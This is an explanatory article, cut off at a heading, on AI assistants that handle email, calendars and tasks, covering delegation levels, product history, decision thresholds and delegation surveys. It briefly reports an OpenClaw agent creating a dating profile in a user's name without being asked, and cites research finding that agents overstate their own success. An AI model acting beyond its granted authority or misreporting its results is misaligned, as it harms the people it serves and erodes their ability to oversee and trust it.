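# AI assistants that manage email and schedules: what users delegate and what follows

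## What is an AI chief of staff?

"AI chief of staff" is a marketing name for an AI assistant that uses a language model to work in a person's email, calendar and task list. The assistant reads incoming messages, picks out the ones that seem to matter, drafts replies and arranges meetings. Some assistants also send messages, fill in forms and pay for things, within limits the user sets. Researchers have tried to build software like this since the early 1990s. It reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026, when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released competing products within about six weeks.

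A project manager might wake up to 60 new emails that an AI assistant has sorted overnight. The assistant shows a few lines listing which client is waiting, what a supplier wants, and what can wait until Friday. It has drafted replies to the supplier and a job candidate. It has also found that a client call now overlaps with a budget review at 2 p.m. The review could move to a free slot on Thursday, but the assistant hasn't moved it because that would affect other people's schedules. The manager rewrites a sentence in one draft, sends both replies, and moves the review.

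The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet* illustrates a busier morning, at a café business that is opening a branch and raising money. A job candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m., and the interview invitations are ready. The other party to a $410,000 contract renewal wants different payment terms. A health permit needs the owner's approval and $640. Customers received 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, and the refunds are in draft. The page is an advertisement and shows no failures, but it does show the intended division of labour, in which the assistant prepares something on every item and the owner decides.

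### The human job

An executive assistant manages an executive's time. The job includes filtering and answering correspondence, keeping the calendar, booking travel, and reminding people of deadlines. A chief of staff is usually more senior. They prepare decisions, follow up on what colleagues promised to do, settle disagreements between departments before they reach the executive, and sometimes speak for the executive in meetings.

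The software does much of an executive assistant's desk work and some of a chief of staff's paperwork. In Anthropic's example, the assistant reads the biographies of six partners at an investment firm, looks up their recent deals and drafts answers to the questions they are likely to ask. Human chiefs of staff do this kind of work too, but much of their job happens away from the screen. Colleagues tell them things they would never put in an email, and a good chief of staff can learn from a conversation in a corridor that a plan will fail and warn the boss. An assistant that works from a mailbox and a calendar can use only what someone wrote down. It also has no standing among colleagues and no job to lose. "Executive assistant" describes most of what these products do more accurately, and *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) compares Duet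 to a secretary.

### Agents, delegation, triage and connectors

An *agent* is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through other software, such as sending a message or moving a meeting. A chatbot that writes a polite refusal for someone to copy becomes an agent when it can send the refusal itself.

*Delegation* means handing over a task together with some authority to decide how to do it. A manager who dictates a letter word for word delegates almost nothing, while one who says "sort out Thursday" delegates many choices, including some the manager may not have realised were there.

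*Triage* is sorting incoming messages by whether they need attention, when they need it, and from whom. Plenty of email needs an answer from somebody other than the person who received it.

A *connector* is the authorised link through which an assistant reads or changes data in another service, such as a mailbox. One link can allow both. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for school administrators, explains that connected apps let ChatGPT retrieve information from services such as Gmail and Outlook and also write back to them. Separate permissions, covered in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, govern when the assistant may read from a linked account and when it may act in it. Two people can therefore connect the same mailbox to the same product and give the assistant very different amounts of authority.

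### Five degrees of delegation

Five degrees are enough to describe most of what people hand over:

1. *Sort.* The assistant labels or ranks incoming messages. The user still reads them.
2. *Summarise.* The user reads the assistant's short account in place of some of the originals.
3. *Draft.* The assistant writes a reply or prepares an invitation. The user edits it and sends it.
4. *Act after approval.* The assistant prepares a complete action, stops, and carries it out once the user accepts.
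5. *Act alone.* The assistant acts under a permission that the user gave earlier. The user learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

The project manager's morning used the first four degrees. The assistant sorted the mail, summarised it, drafted two replies, and waited for the manager to choose before changing the calendar. If the manager had told it a month earlier to "always move internal meetings when a client needs the slot", it would have moved the budget review without asking, which is the fifth degree.

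An assistant's degree of autonomy can vary by task, even within one product. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives examples from OpenAI's assistant, called a Dot. A Dot can check apartment listings in the background without asking. If it finds that something the user recently bought has gone on sale, it asks before requesting a refund of the difference. It never completes a purchase without the user's approval.

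The user clicks a button whether an assistant drafts a message or acts after approval, but a draft is left for the user to finish and send, while approval only requires them to accept or reject finished work. The later section on approval considers whether people check that work as carefully.

The list also ranks tasks by how much authority the user gives up, which is different from how much can go wrong. Filing a lawyer's letter under "newsletters" may do more damage than accepting a lunch invitation without asking, even though sorting email requires less authority.

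### Three decades of attempts

*Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, a 1994 paper by MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes, described programs that watched how a person handled email and meeting requests and learned to predict what that person would do next. Each prediction had a confidence score, and the user set two thresholds. The agent offered a suggestion when the score passed the lower "tell-me" threshold and acted by itself when it passed the higher "do-it" threshold. The do-it threshold is a numerical boundary between the fourth and fifth degrees. Maes also argued that an agent that starts out ignorant and learns from its user has an advantage over one that arrives fully programmed, because the user can come to trust it gradually.

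The largest early attempt was CALO, short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". The research institute SRI International led the project from 2003 to 2008 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and more than 300 researchers at 25 institutions took part. CALO's functions would still suit a new product today: ranking information by project and importance, preparing documents, transcribing meetings and tracking who had agreed to do what, assembling reading packs before meetings, and learning when its user liked to schedule things. Every year, evaluators tested the system with 153 questions that an administrative assistant might face, to measure how much it had learned through use. CALO never became a product under its own name, but its best-known descendant is Siri, the voice assistant that Apple later built into the iPhone.

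The tools that reached ordinary inboxes were narrower. Priority Inbox, which Google added to Gmail in 2010, only sorted messages. It estimated how likely a person was to act on each one and put the likeliest at the top.

Scheduling proved harder. In 2017 Justin Cranshaw and colleagues at Microsoft described Calendar.help, an assistant that users could copy into an email thread to find a meeting time. Software handled the routine steps. When it could not interpret a message, it passed a small question to a human worker, and when a request was too unusual to break into small questions, a worker took over the whole request. Software in 2017 could not reliably interpret the sentences people write when arranging meetings, such as "Thursday after lunch, unless Ana's flight is late". Keverenge reports that OpenAI now plans to give Dots their own email addresses so that users can copy one into a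 scheduling thread. The interface is nearly the same as in 2017, but a language model now does the interpretation that Microsoft left to people.

### What language models changed

CALO's developers had to combine many separate technologies, each for a different task. A language model can do much of that work by itself: read a thread, work out what the sender wants, write a reply and choose which function of the calendar software to call. Users can also give instructions in ordinary sentences instead of filling in forms or writing filters, as older tools required. This flexibility has a drawback, because a language model can nearly always produce a plausible next step, even when it has misinterpreted the request, whereas an old scheduling program would stop or prompt the user if it could not parse one.

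OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) presented a version of ChatGPT that could look at a user's calendar, brief the user on upcoming client meetings based on recent news, and operate websites on its own computer. All the examples began with a user's request.

Developers next let assistants start work unprompted. OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name, popularised assistants that people run for themselves and message as they would a colleague. The large companies followed. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks for unpaid invoices in connected accounts and drafts reminders without waiting for a prompt. Users no longer have to work out what to ask for, but they also no longer choose every task the assistant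 takes up.

### The products in December 2026

Meta launched Muse for the general public on September 8, 2026. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reports that it went straight to the top of the app download charts. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer Lance Ulanoff describes letting Muse look through an inbox. In a single sitting, Muse found an important message that Ulanoff had missed, drafted a reply, revised it with Ulanoff and sent it. Muse is also moving towards office work. On September 29, Meta connected it to a range of tools that small businesses use.

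OpenAI announced Dots on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each one has its own computer in the cloud, where it can keep working after the user closes the app. The user gives a Dot a goal and decides what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write custom rules and that a separate check runs before a Dot acts. At first OpenAI offered Dots to individuals only on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the company extended them to the $20 Plus plan on December 2. Cost had been an obstacle because an assistant that works all day uses far more computing power than a chatbot that waits for questions. OpenAI now routes many of a Dot's tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announces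 that the offer also extends to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

Anthropic announced Claude Duet on October 21 as a research preview, an early version the company expects to learn from. Duet is for professionals and small-business owners. It sends a morning brief, checks connected accounts during the day, and writes to the user when it has finished something or needs a decision. It starts with the *memory* the user has already built up in Claude, which consists of facts and preferences that the assistant stores and reuses in later sessions. According to Dotson, an automatic classifier screens Duet's actions for leaks of sensitive information, and Duet checks with the user before important steps. Duet is "always on" only in a loose sense. Shao reports that it checks connected accounts every few hours, because constant checking would use up the subscriber's quota, which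 Duet shares with ordinary Claude chats. An urgent email could therefore sit unread for most of a morning.

Microsoft entered this market earlier with a different kind of product, one that summarised threads and drafted replies when someone asked. This was Copilot for its office software, which went on sale to large companies in November 2023 at $30 per user per month. Google's competitor is Gemini Spark, which the company has reportedly renamed Tasks.

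OpenClaw differs from all of these because users run it themselves, on their own machines, rather than through a company. It takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram and works with whichever language model the user connects. What it can do depends on the access it has. In early 2026, a computer science student, Jack Luo, discovered that an OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile in Luo's name and was screening matches, which Luo had not told it to do. One of the project's maintainers warned that people who cannot use a command line should not run OpenClaw.

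| Product | Launch | Access and price | Usual degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Muse | September 8, 2026 | Free where available | Flags and drafts; can send email |
| OpenAI Dots | September 29, 2026 | ChatGPT Plus ($20 a month), Pro (from $100), business and enterprise plans | User chooses what it does alone; every purchase needs approval |
| Claude Duet | October 21, 2026 | Waitlist for US Pro and Max subscribers; later price not announced | Briefs and drafts; asks before important actions |
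| Microsoft Copilot | November 2023 | $30 per user per month at launch | At launch, summarised and drafted on request |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Free and open-source; running a commercial model costs extra | Acts alone within the access the user grants |

### How many people use them

The best public figure on how many people use these assistants is for Meta's Muse. On October 21, about six weeks after the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created a Muse agent. He added that daily use was roughly a quarter, Shao reports. If he meant a quarter of the same 10 million, about 2.5 million people use Muse each day, which is a lot for a product six weeks old. Both figures come from the company and date from a period when many users were trying something new. It is also unclear what counts as "use" when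 an assistant works in the background.

Other figures are weaker evidence of regular use. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, but starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it. Availability is also a poor guide to use. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, eligible organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan have had Dots switched on since November 18 unless an administrator opts out, so many employees who never asked for a Dot can now create one.

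None of these counts separates people who hand over a work inbox from people who want help with a smaller task. Keverenge recommends Muse to readers who just need an agent to watch eBay listings, and Meta counts such a person in its total the same way it counts a manager whose assistant answers email.

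## How does an assistant decide what to show, draft or do?

A language model makes only some of the choices involved in handling an email. Ordinary software, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call the *harness* in *Work Agents*, fetches the message and selects what else the model will see. The model then proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model sees in the next round.

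Suppose a supplier writes to the project manager on a Monday: "I can't make Thursday at three. Could we talk on Friday morning? Also, we need your signed order form by noon on Wednesday to keep the delivery date." The email contains two requests, and the more urgent one comes second.

### One email, step by step

The connector gives the harness a set of *tools*, which are single operations such as searching messages or sending one. Shlok's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026) examined OpenAI's agent for office work from the outside and found that most of its connections offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. A user can schedule the agent to run at an exact time, in a loose window such as "in the morning", or when a condition is met. The supplier's message may therefore sit in the mailbox for a while before the assistant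 checks it.

Some messages never reach the model. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, AI Inbox, a Gmail feature that lists to-dos and topics, draws only on the mailbox's Primary tab. It leaves out anything the user has archived, muted or snoozed, and it does not support attachments. If the supplier had put the Wednesday deadline in an attached PDF, AI Inbox would have missed it. Android Authority reported that when Google introduced the feature, it could read emailed calendar invitations but not the calendar itself, so it could not have checked whether Friday morning was free.

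The harness then gives the model the new message, the rest of the thread, the user's instructions and some stored memory. Shlok found that memory in ChatGPT Work is mainly a running profile of the user that OpenAI's software writes in the background. The agent can use this profile but can't edit it, and it has to call a separate tool to look up older conversations. For the supplier's email, the most useful fact in memory might be that no other supplier can deliver before the product launch. Without that fact, the email looks like routine rescheduling.

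The model can judge urgency from both the wording of a message and evidence about its sender. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* lists some of the signals AI Inbox uses to identify important people: whom the user emails often, who is in the user's contacts, and what relationships the software can infer from the messages. These signals favour people the user already knows, so the model would have to recognise the importance of a regulator's first email from its content.

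The model also turns the message into items that software can track, in this case "move Thursday's call to Friday morning" and "return the signed order form, due Wednesday at noon". The assistant compares both with the items already open. If last week's email also asked for the order form, the assistant should add the new deadline to the existing entry rather than create a duplicate.

The assistant can now file the message, tell the manager about it, draft a reply or use a calendar tool, and one email may need several of these. The manager has to sign the order form in person, so the assistant tells her about the form and its deadline. For the call, it searches Friday's calendar and drafts a reply offering ten o'clock. Each result can change the next step. If Friday were full, for example, the assistant would draft a different reply.

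The harness should also check that an action took effect. Xu and colleagues give the example of AndroidWorld, a test that counts a messaging task as complete only when the message appears in the phone's database. An email assistant can similarly check the sent folder, which is much stronger evidence than the model's statement that the reply went out.

### Keeping track of what is finished

After the assistant reports the order form on Monday, the form stays open until the manager signs it and the supplier receives it. The assistant may run several times before then, and a language model keeps no record between runs, so the harness has to store one.

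Microsoft's *From 150 Unread to Zero Stress* (2026) gives an example of what happens without such a record. Desi Villanueva, a sales engineer at the company, connected a coding assistant to work email and Teams chats through an MCP connector. The first version was a single prompt that sorted everything into three groups: action required, review needed, and informational. Getting the groups right took several rewrites. One instruction that remained limited the first group to cases where someone had directly asked Villanueva to do something, and added, "Being CC'd does NOT count."

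The sorting worked, but the same items kept reappearing on later runs. Even a resolved item could return because someone had reacted to an old message or opened the group chat. The model classed the thread as recently active, and nothing in it recorded that Villanueva had already dealt with the item.

Villanueva's solution was a persistent index, a plain text file with one line for each item the assistant had ever reported. Each line gives the sender and subject, the dates the item first and last appeared, and a status of open, resolved or snoozed. Resolved items also have a note on how they ended. The assistant reads the file at the start of each run and leaves resolved items out of the new report. The user can update the file in conversation, for example by asking the assistant to snooze item five until Friday.

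The index has to recognise items it already contains, but subject lines are unreliable because "Request for IAC Slot" may come back as "Fwd: Request for IAC Slot – Integration Discussion". Villanueva therefore has the model match items by meaning, which works better than comparing text. But if the matching is too loose and the supplier sends a second order form next month, the model would treat it as the form the manager has already signed and hide it. Matching too strictly is a much smaller problem, since the manager would just see the same form twice. Microsoft's example doesn't show how often either mistake happens.

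The index also can't include what the assistant never retrieved. When Villanueva asked for three weeks of email at once, the request timed out. The workflow now requests one week at a time. If that fails, it requests the top ten items, then the top five, and finally skips the week and notes the gap. A report may therefore contain only five items from a busy week but look complete to a user who doesn't read the notes.

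The assistant or the user also has to decide when an item is resolved. Android Authority reported that AI Inbox inferred this from whether the user had read, archived or deleted the email. Reading an email is poor evidence that its task is done, because the manager might open the supplier's message on a train and forget about the form. Google has since added a "Mark done" button, which is more reliable but gives the user another small job.

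### Limits, preferences and facts outside the calendar

When an assistant looks for a time for the supplier's call, some conditions are hard limits. Both people must be free, the time must fall within working hours in both time zones, and the manager can't be in two cities at once. Software can check these exactly if it has the information. It can then rank the remaining slots by the manager's preferences, which might include morning calls or one afternoon a week without calls.

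It is harder for an assistant to account for what the calendar leaves out. An empty Friday morning may follow a late flight that the manager booked through a personal account. The manager may be too tired for a difficult negotiation after two hours of interviews. When two meetings conflict, the calendar shows their times and attendees, but seldom that one attendee can delay the other's budget. A human assistant learns much of this by working with the same person for months.

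In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could also learn a person's priorities. They built year-long calendars for ten invented employees in two invented organisations. Each employee had priorities hidden from the model, such as leadership duties or sensitivity to deadlines. In each of 104 rounds per employee, the model saw an organisation chart, the calendar and a set of overlapping meetings. It had to accept one meeting and decline the rest, and then received feedback.

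Li and colleagues found that the models they tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly improved over the year. Between the first quarter and the last, the best model cut its error rate by about 16%, and several models got worse. Showing the models more of the past decisions did not reliably help.

Li and colleagues then gave a model a small external memory for strategies, such as which attendees or topics take priority. They trained the model to update and use these strategies, and its errors fell by 76% over the year. The training seems to matter as well as the storage, because an agent with another form of memory and no such training got worse. All the ready-made models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may learn better. The benchmark is also easier than a real office in that every conflict has a single right answer and the employee's priorities never change.

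Adam Engst objects in TidBITS's *Why AI Agents Fill Me with Dread* that priorities change. He ignores the county's emails about roadworks, except on days when a trip uses one of those roads. He argues that the importance of such a message changes daily, and that an assistant that kept asking about it would defeat the purpose of delegating.

The roadworks example is weaker than it looks, because an assistant that can see the day's appointments and their addresses in the calendar can work out the likely route and show the email only when it matters. Choosing a restaurant, another of Engst's examples, is harder because it depends on what a person feels like eating that night and how far they are willing to drive. No connector supplies that information, so the assistant has to guess or ask.

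### Memory and standing rules

An assistant can get some of the missing facts from memory, though memory can contain guesses. It can get others from a *standing rule*, an instruction the user has stated that applies to all later cases, such as "never accept meetings before nine". Both let the assistant settle a question without asking the user again.

A standing rule can also encode judgement about people. *I gave my AI agents a chief-of-staff job description*, an essay by a user who published the workflow as open-source software, describes rules for announcing an absence. The original plan was to tell the executive assistants first, so that they could protect their bosses' calendars, and the boss and the chief executive a little later. The agent pointed out that the boss might then hear the news from an executive assistant. Reversing the order would have given the assistants less time to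 prepare.

The solution was one email to the boss and the chief executive, with their assistants copied. The configuration makes this email "draft only", so the agent writes it but the user always sends it. A second rule blocks any post to the team's group chat until the user has sent it. A separate program, the validator, rejects any configuration that omits this second rule or lets the agent send the email. Every work notice must also state who will make decisions during the absence and whether the user is reachable. If either is missing, the agent must stop.

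Other rules cover the calendar. Each evening, the agents check whether every meeting on the next working day is real, has been answered and prepared for, and is physically possible. They also check whether the day exceeds the workload limit set by the user. They can block out time to prevent last-minute bookings, but can release only the blocks they created. For quiet absences, such as medical appointments or family matters, the agents tell as few people as possible and suppress all group announcements.

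The user has written down who outranks whom, so the model doesn't have to guess, and ordinary software can enforce much of what the user wrote. But there is little evidence that this works. The first live run consisted of five messages to the user's fitness trainer and family, and the user read and sent each one. It did not include the workplace rules, where the order of messages matters most.

An assistant can also keep following a standing rule that no longer serves its purpose. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful material on AI in education later began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and for months the tool filtered it out without an error message. The only sign of a problem was that colleagues kept sending papers the tool should have found.

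A rule that hides things should therefore fail visibly where possible. For example, the email clean-up in the absence workflow covers different accounts depending on the workspace, and the agent stops if it receives a workspace name it doesn't recognise. With a less careful design, the agent would find no matching accounts and report that there was nothing to clean up. Stopping protects against a typing error, but it wouldn't have helped Illingworth, whose rule was valid and worked exactly as written. Only a periodic review of the rules, or of a sample of what they exclude, would catch that kind of failure.

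*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act unprompted, warns that longer memory can bring stale information, facts about the wrong person and greater privacy risks. It recommends storing each memory's source, a confidence level and how long to keep it. An assistant could then treat "prefers morning calls" differently depending on whether the user said it last week or the software inferred it from three meetings two years ago.

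### LookOut and the choice to act, ask or do nothing

Even with good memory and clear rules, the assistant will often be unsure what the user wants. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out a method for choosing under that uncertainty. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, tested the ideas in LookOut, an agent for scheduling meetings in Microsoft Outlook.

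When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at the calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether to go ahead, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and save. If LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the most likely week instead, following Horvitz's principle that an uncertain agent should do less and get it right.

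Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offer to match. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and listened for the answer. It waited longer if it heard "hmmm", and if the user was too busy to reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading an email, LookOut saved that email as another example of a scheduling message to learn from.

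Users of Maes's agents had to choose the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds themselves. Horvitz showed how to calculate such thresholds by giving each possible outcome a value. There are four outcomes, because the software either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. The software then chooses the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

A simplified version measures everything against doing nothing, which counts as zero. Let p be the chance that the user wants the action, G the gain if they do, and L the loss if they don't. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when:

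p > L / (L + G)

If the loss from a wrong action equals the gain from a right one, the assistant should act when the action is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 90% if the loss is nine times the gain.

Now let c be the cost to the user of answering a question. Assume that the user always answers correctly and that the assistant then does what the user wants. Asking is worth pG − c, because the user still gets the gain when the action is right and avoids the loss when it is wrong. Asking therefore beats acting when:

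(1 − p)L > c

The left side is the average loss from acting on a guess, and the right side is the burden of asking the user instead. Asking must also be better than doing nothing, which it is when pG, the expected value of the help, is greater than c. If pG is less than c, the assistant should leave the user alone.

Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to language models. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent estimates how much a possible question would improve its decision, given how ambiguous the request is and how serious a mistake would be, then subtracts a penalty for the effort the question demands. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. It is also more practical, because nobody has to choose a new threshold for every kind of task.

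### Two cases in minutes

Suppose an assistant can save a user 5 seconds by filing an unwanted newsletter out of sight, but the user would have to search for 60 seconds if they wanted it. The threshold for filing is 60 / (60 + 5), or about 0.92, so the assistant should file the newsletter only if it is more than 92% sure the user doesn't want it.

Filing a newsletter saves an average of 1.75 seconds per message if the assistant has a 95% chance of being right, but loses 1.5 seconds if the chance is 90%. Answering a question about it would take the user 15 seconds, three times the most the assistant could save, so the assistant should leave a doubtful newsletter in the inbox.

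Sending a reply has very different stakes. Suppose that a correct reply saves the user 2 minutes, a wrong one takes 120 minutes to put right, and answering a question from the assistant takes a quarter of a minute. Sending the reply is better than doing nothing when p, the probability that it is correct, is above 120 / 122, or about 0.984. But asking first is better than either unless p exceeds 1 − 0.25 / 120, or about 0.998, so the assistant should send the reply without asking only if it expects to be wrong less than once in 480 times.

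The table gives the average result in minutes at four levels of confidence. Doing nothing is always zero.

| Chance that the reply is right | Ask first | Send without asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.05 | −107.8 | Do nothing |
| 90% | +1.55 | −10.2 | Ask |
| 99% | +1.73 | +0.78 | Ask |
| 99.9% | +1.75 | +1.88 | Send |

At 99.9%, sending without asking saves only about 8 seconds compared with asking first, but at 90% it loses nearly 12 minutes. For actions like this one, asking too seldom can waste far more time than asking too often.

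The probability p needs a careful definition. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and the user could correct the details before saving. For a reply that goes out immediately, p must also cover the wording. If there is a 98% chance that the user wants to answer the supplier and a 95% chance that the draft says the right thing, the chance of both is about 93%.

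### Looking for the answer before asking

Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and doing nothing leaves out a fourth option, searching for the missing fact, which current assistants do easily. The manager's preferred time for supplier calls may be in an old email. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this option mathematically for several agents that share one human.

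In their model, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer is less likely to be there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the mailbox contains the manager's preference, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two failures, 14%. At some point, asking the manager becomes a better choice than searching again.

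The assistant doesn't always have to finish searching before it asks the user. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the user can answer while the agent does that work. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In the supplier's case, the assistant could ask about Friday while it prepares the order form for signature.

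### What the simple rule omits

The loss L in the two cases counts only the user's own time. Suppose the user loses 10 minutes when the assistant moves a meeting by mistake and saves 2 when the move is correct. The threshold is 10 / 12, or about 0.83. If eight other people also lose 10 minutes each, the total loss is 90 minutes and the threshold rises to about 0.98. An assistant that learns only from its user's reactions is unlikely to learn the higher threshold, since the other eight may never complain to the user.

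Some actions should be off limits whatever the calculation gives. With a large enough G, such as from a very good bargain, the formula would let an assistant spend money without permission. Tang and colleagues therefore treat authorisation as a hard limit. The assistant first removes every action that the user has not permitted or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the rest. In their scheme, an assistant can't infer permission from behaviour, so even after a user has accepted twenty drafts in a row, it still needs permission to send the next one.

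The rule also needs a reliable p, and language models tend to overestimate their own success. In one comparison in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini estimated after finishing their tasks that they had succeeded 77% of the time, when the actual rate was 22%. Telling an agent to look for faults in the work tended to improve its estimates but did not remove the bias. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that confidence was consistently higher than actual success. The scores were still useful for ranking, so an assistant might be able to identify the ten drafts most likely to be wrong even if it couldn't give a reliable probability for any of them.

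Training can make an agent's confidence estimates more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for estimates that matched how its tasks turned out. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. That might be accurate enough for a decision with a threshold near 0.5, but it is far too coarse for the reply, where the assistant should ask at 0.99 and may send at 0.999. If the assistant estimates p at 0.999 but the true value is 0.95, sending without asking loses an average of 4.1 minutes per reply, while asking first would have gained 1.65 minutes.

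User feedback only partly corrects p. Tang and colleagues point out that users can reject a bad suggestion, but when the assistant stays silent, it usually gets no feedback on whether they wanted help. If it learns only from accepted suggestions, it will favour times when people readily accept help and may miss those when they need it most.

Finally, c varies. The first question of the day may take 15 seconds, but the twentieth may take longer because it interrupts someone who has already lost their train of thought several times. In the reply example, raising c to a full minute lowers the threshold for sending without asking from 0.998 to about 0.992. Once c reaches about 2 minutes, asking is never the best choice. Followed literally, the rule therefore lets the assistant act alone more often when its user is too busy to notice a mistake.

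One remedy is to limit total interruptions. Tang and colleagues propose a budget for them, so that a minor question now leaves less room for a more important one later. Wang and colleagues separate the cost of notifying a person from the cost of answering, and show that the best order for questions depends on everything else that is waiting. Their method for coordinating questions reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average against three common rules for when to ask, in simulated tasks where the human always answered correctly. A morning brief like Duet's applies a simpler version of this idea by putting several questions into one interruption, but the user then has to give each one proper attention, a problem for the later section on approval. Grouping works only for questions that can wait. The supplier's order form is due on Wednesday at noon, so a question about it that misses Wednesday's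 brief needs its own interruption.

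## Which tasks do people hand over, and which do they keep?

Horvitz's rule requires estimating what the user wants, which varies by task. Someone may let an assistant book a meeting but not write to the person they are meeting. Researchers have mostly studied these choices by asking people what they would delegate. Records of what people actually delegate are scarcer, and few of them concern email or calendars.

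### What people would like to delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario from every area. For the main question, respondents rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). They also named a monthly price they would pay.

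| Area of life | Example of a scenario | Average desired automation (0–4) | Median monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 | $3 |
| Communication | Drafting messages and emails | 2.37 | $5 |
| Learning | Making flashcards from study materials | 2.26 | $5 |
| Household | Adjusting lighting and temperature | 2.09 | $5 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 | $5 |
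| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 | $5 |
| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 | $5 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 | $2 |

In 25.3% of answers about communication, people chose to give the AI the entire task, the highest share of any area. The share for workplace tasks was 11.1%. The two areas covered different kinds of task, so the gap doesn't show that people want to keep AI out of their jobs. The workplace scenarios covered expense claims, job applications, screening applicants, watching for security threats, and writing about matters such as performance reviews. None of them involved sorting an inbox or keeping a calendar. Drafting emails and scheduling appointments came under communication, along with translation, summarising conversations and dealing with customer service. Much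 of what an email assistant does therefore belongs to the area where people wanted to delegate more, even if they use it at work.

Tasks in the same area also differed in ways the averages don't show. Each scenario received fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare single tasks reliably. Respondents would pay the most for help with workplace tasks even though they wanted to delegate them less, so a weaker wish to delegate didn't mean that they valued the help less.

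Respondents who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should do the task. For appointment scheduling, 76.8% of the usable answers asked for what Wheeler and colleagues call autonomous execution. This category includes any request for the AI to take an action or produce a finished piece of work, even if the user wants to approve it first. It is therefore broader than the fifth degree of delegation, in which the assistant acts alone. One respondent wanted the AI to find and coordinate times but to ask before confirming any appointment.

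Wheeler and colleagues describe a recurring preference for *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does most of the task and the person keeps the consequential decisions. Their coding gives weaker support for this, because only 8.8% of answers across all tasks explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the person. However, many respondents may have taken a final say for granted, and the survey had no direct question about approval.

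Trust had the strongest association with willingness to delegate. The statistical model predicts that someone who rates their trust in the AI agent at 4 out of 5 will want about 0.95 points more automation than someone who rates it at 2 but is the same on every other variable in the model. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between travel and mental health. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to delegate more of it. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less.

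Privacy concern made almost no difference to people's willingness to delegate once the model adjusted for other factors, including trust. People may still care about privacy, because someone who expects an agent to leak medical records will probably trust it less, and adjusting for trust removes that part of privacy's effect. It is also uncertain whether trust leads people to delegate or the reverse. Respondents answered the questions about trust and delegation in one sitting, and someone eager to be rid of a chore may talk themselves into trusting an agent that offers to do it.

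The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants had to imagine an AI that could already do the whole task. They were also unusually familiar with AI. About 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable, and 54% used a language model every day. Less experienced people might delegate less, and even these participants might change their minds after an assistant sent the wrong email.

### Workers and their own jobs

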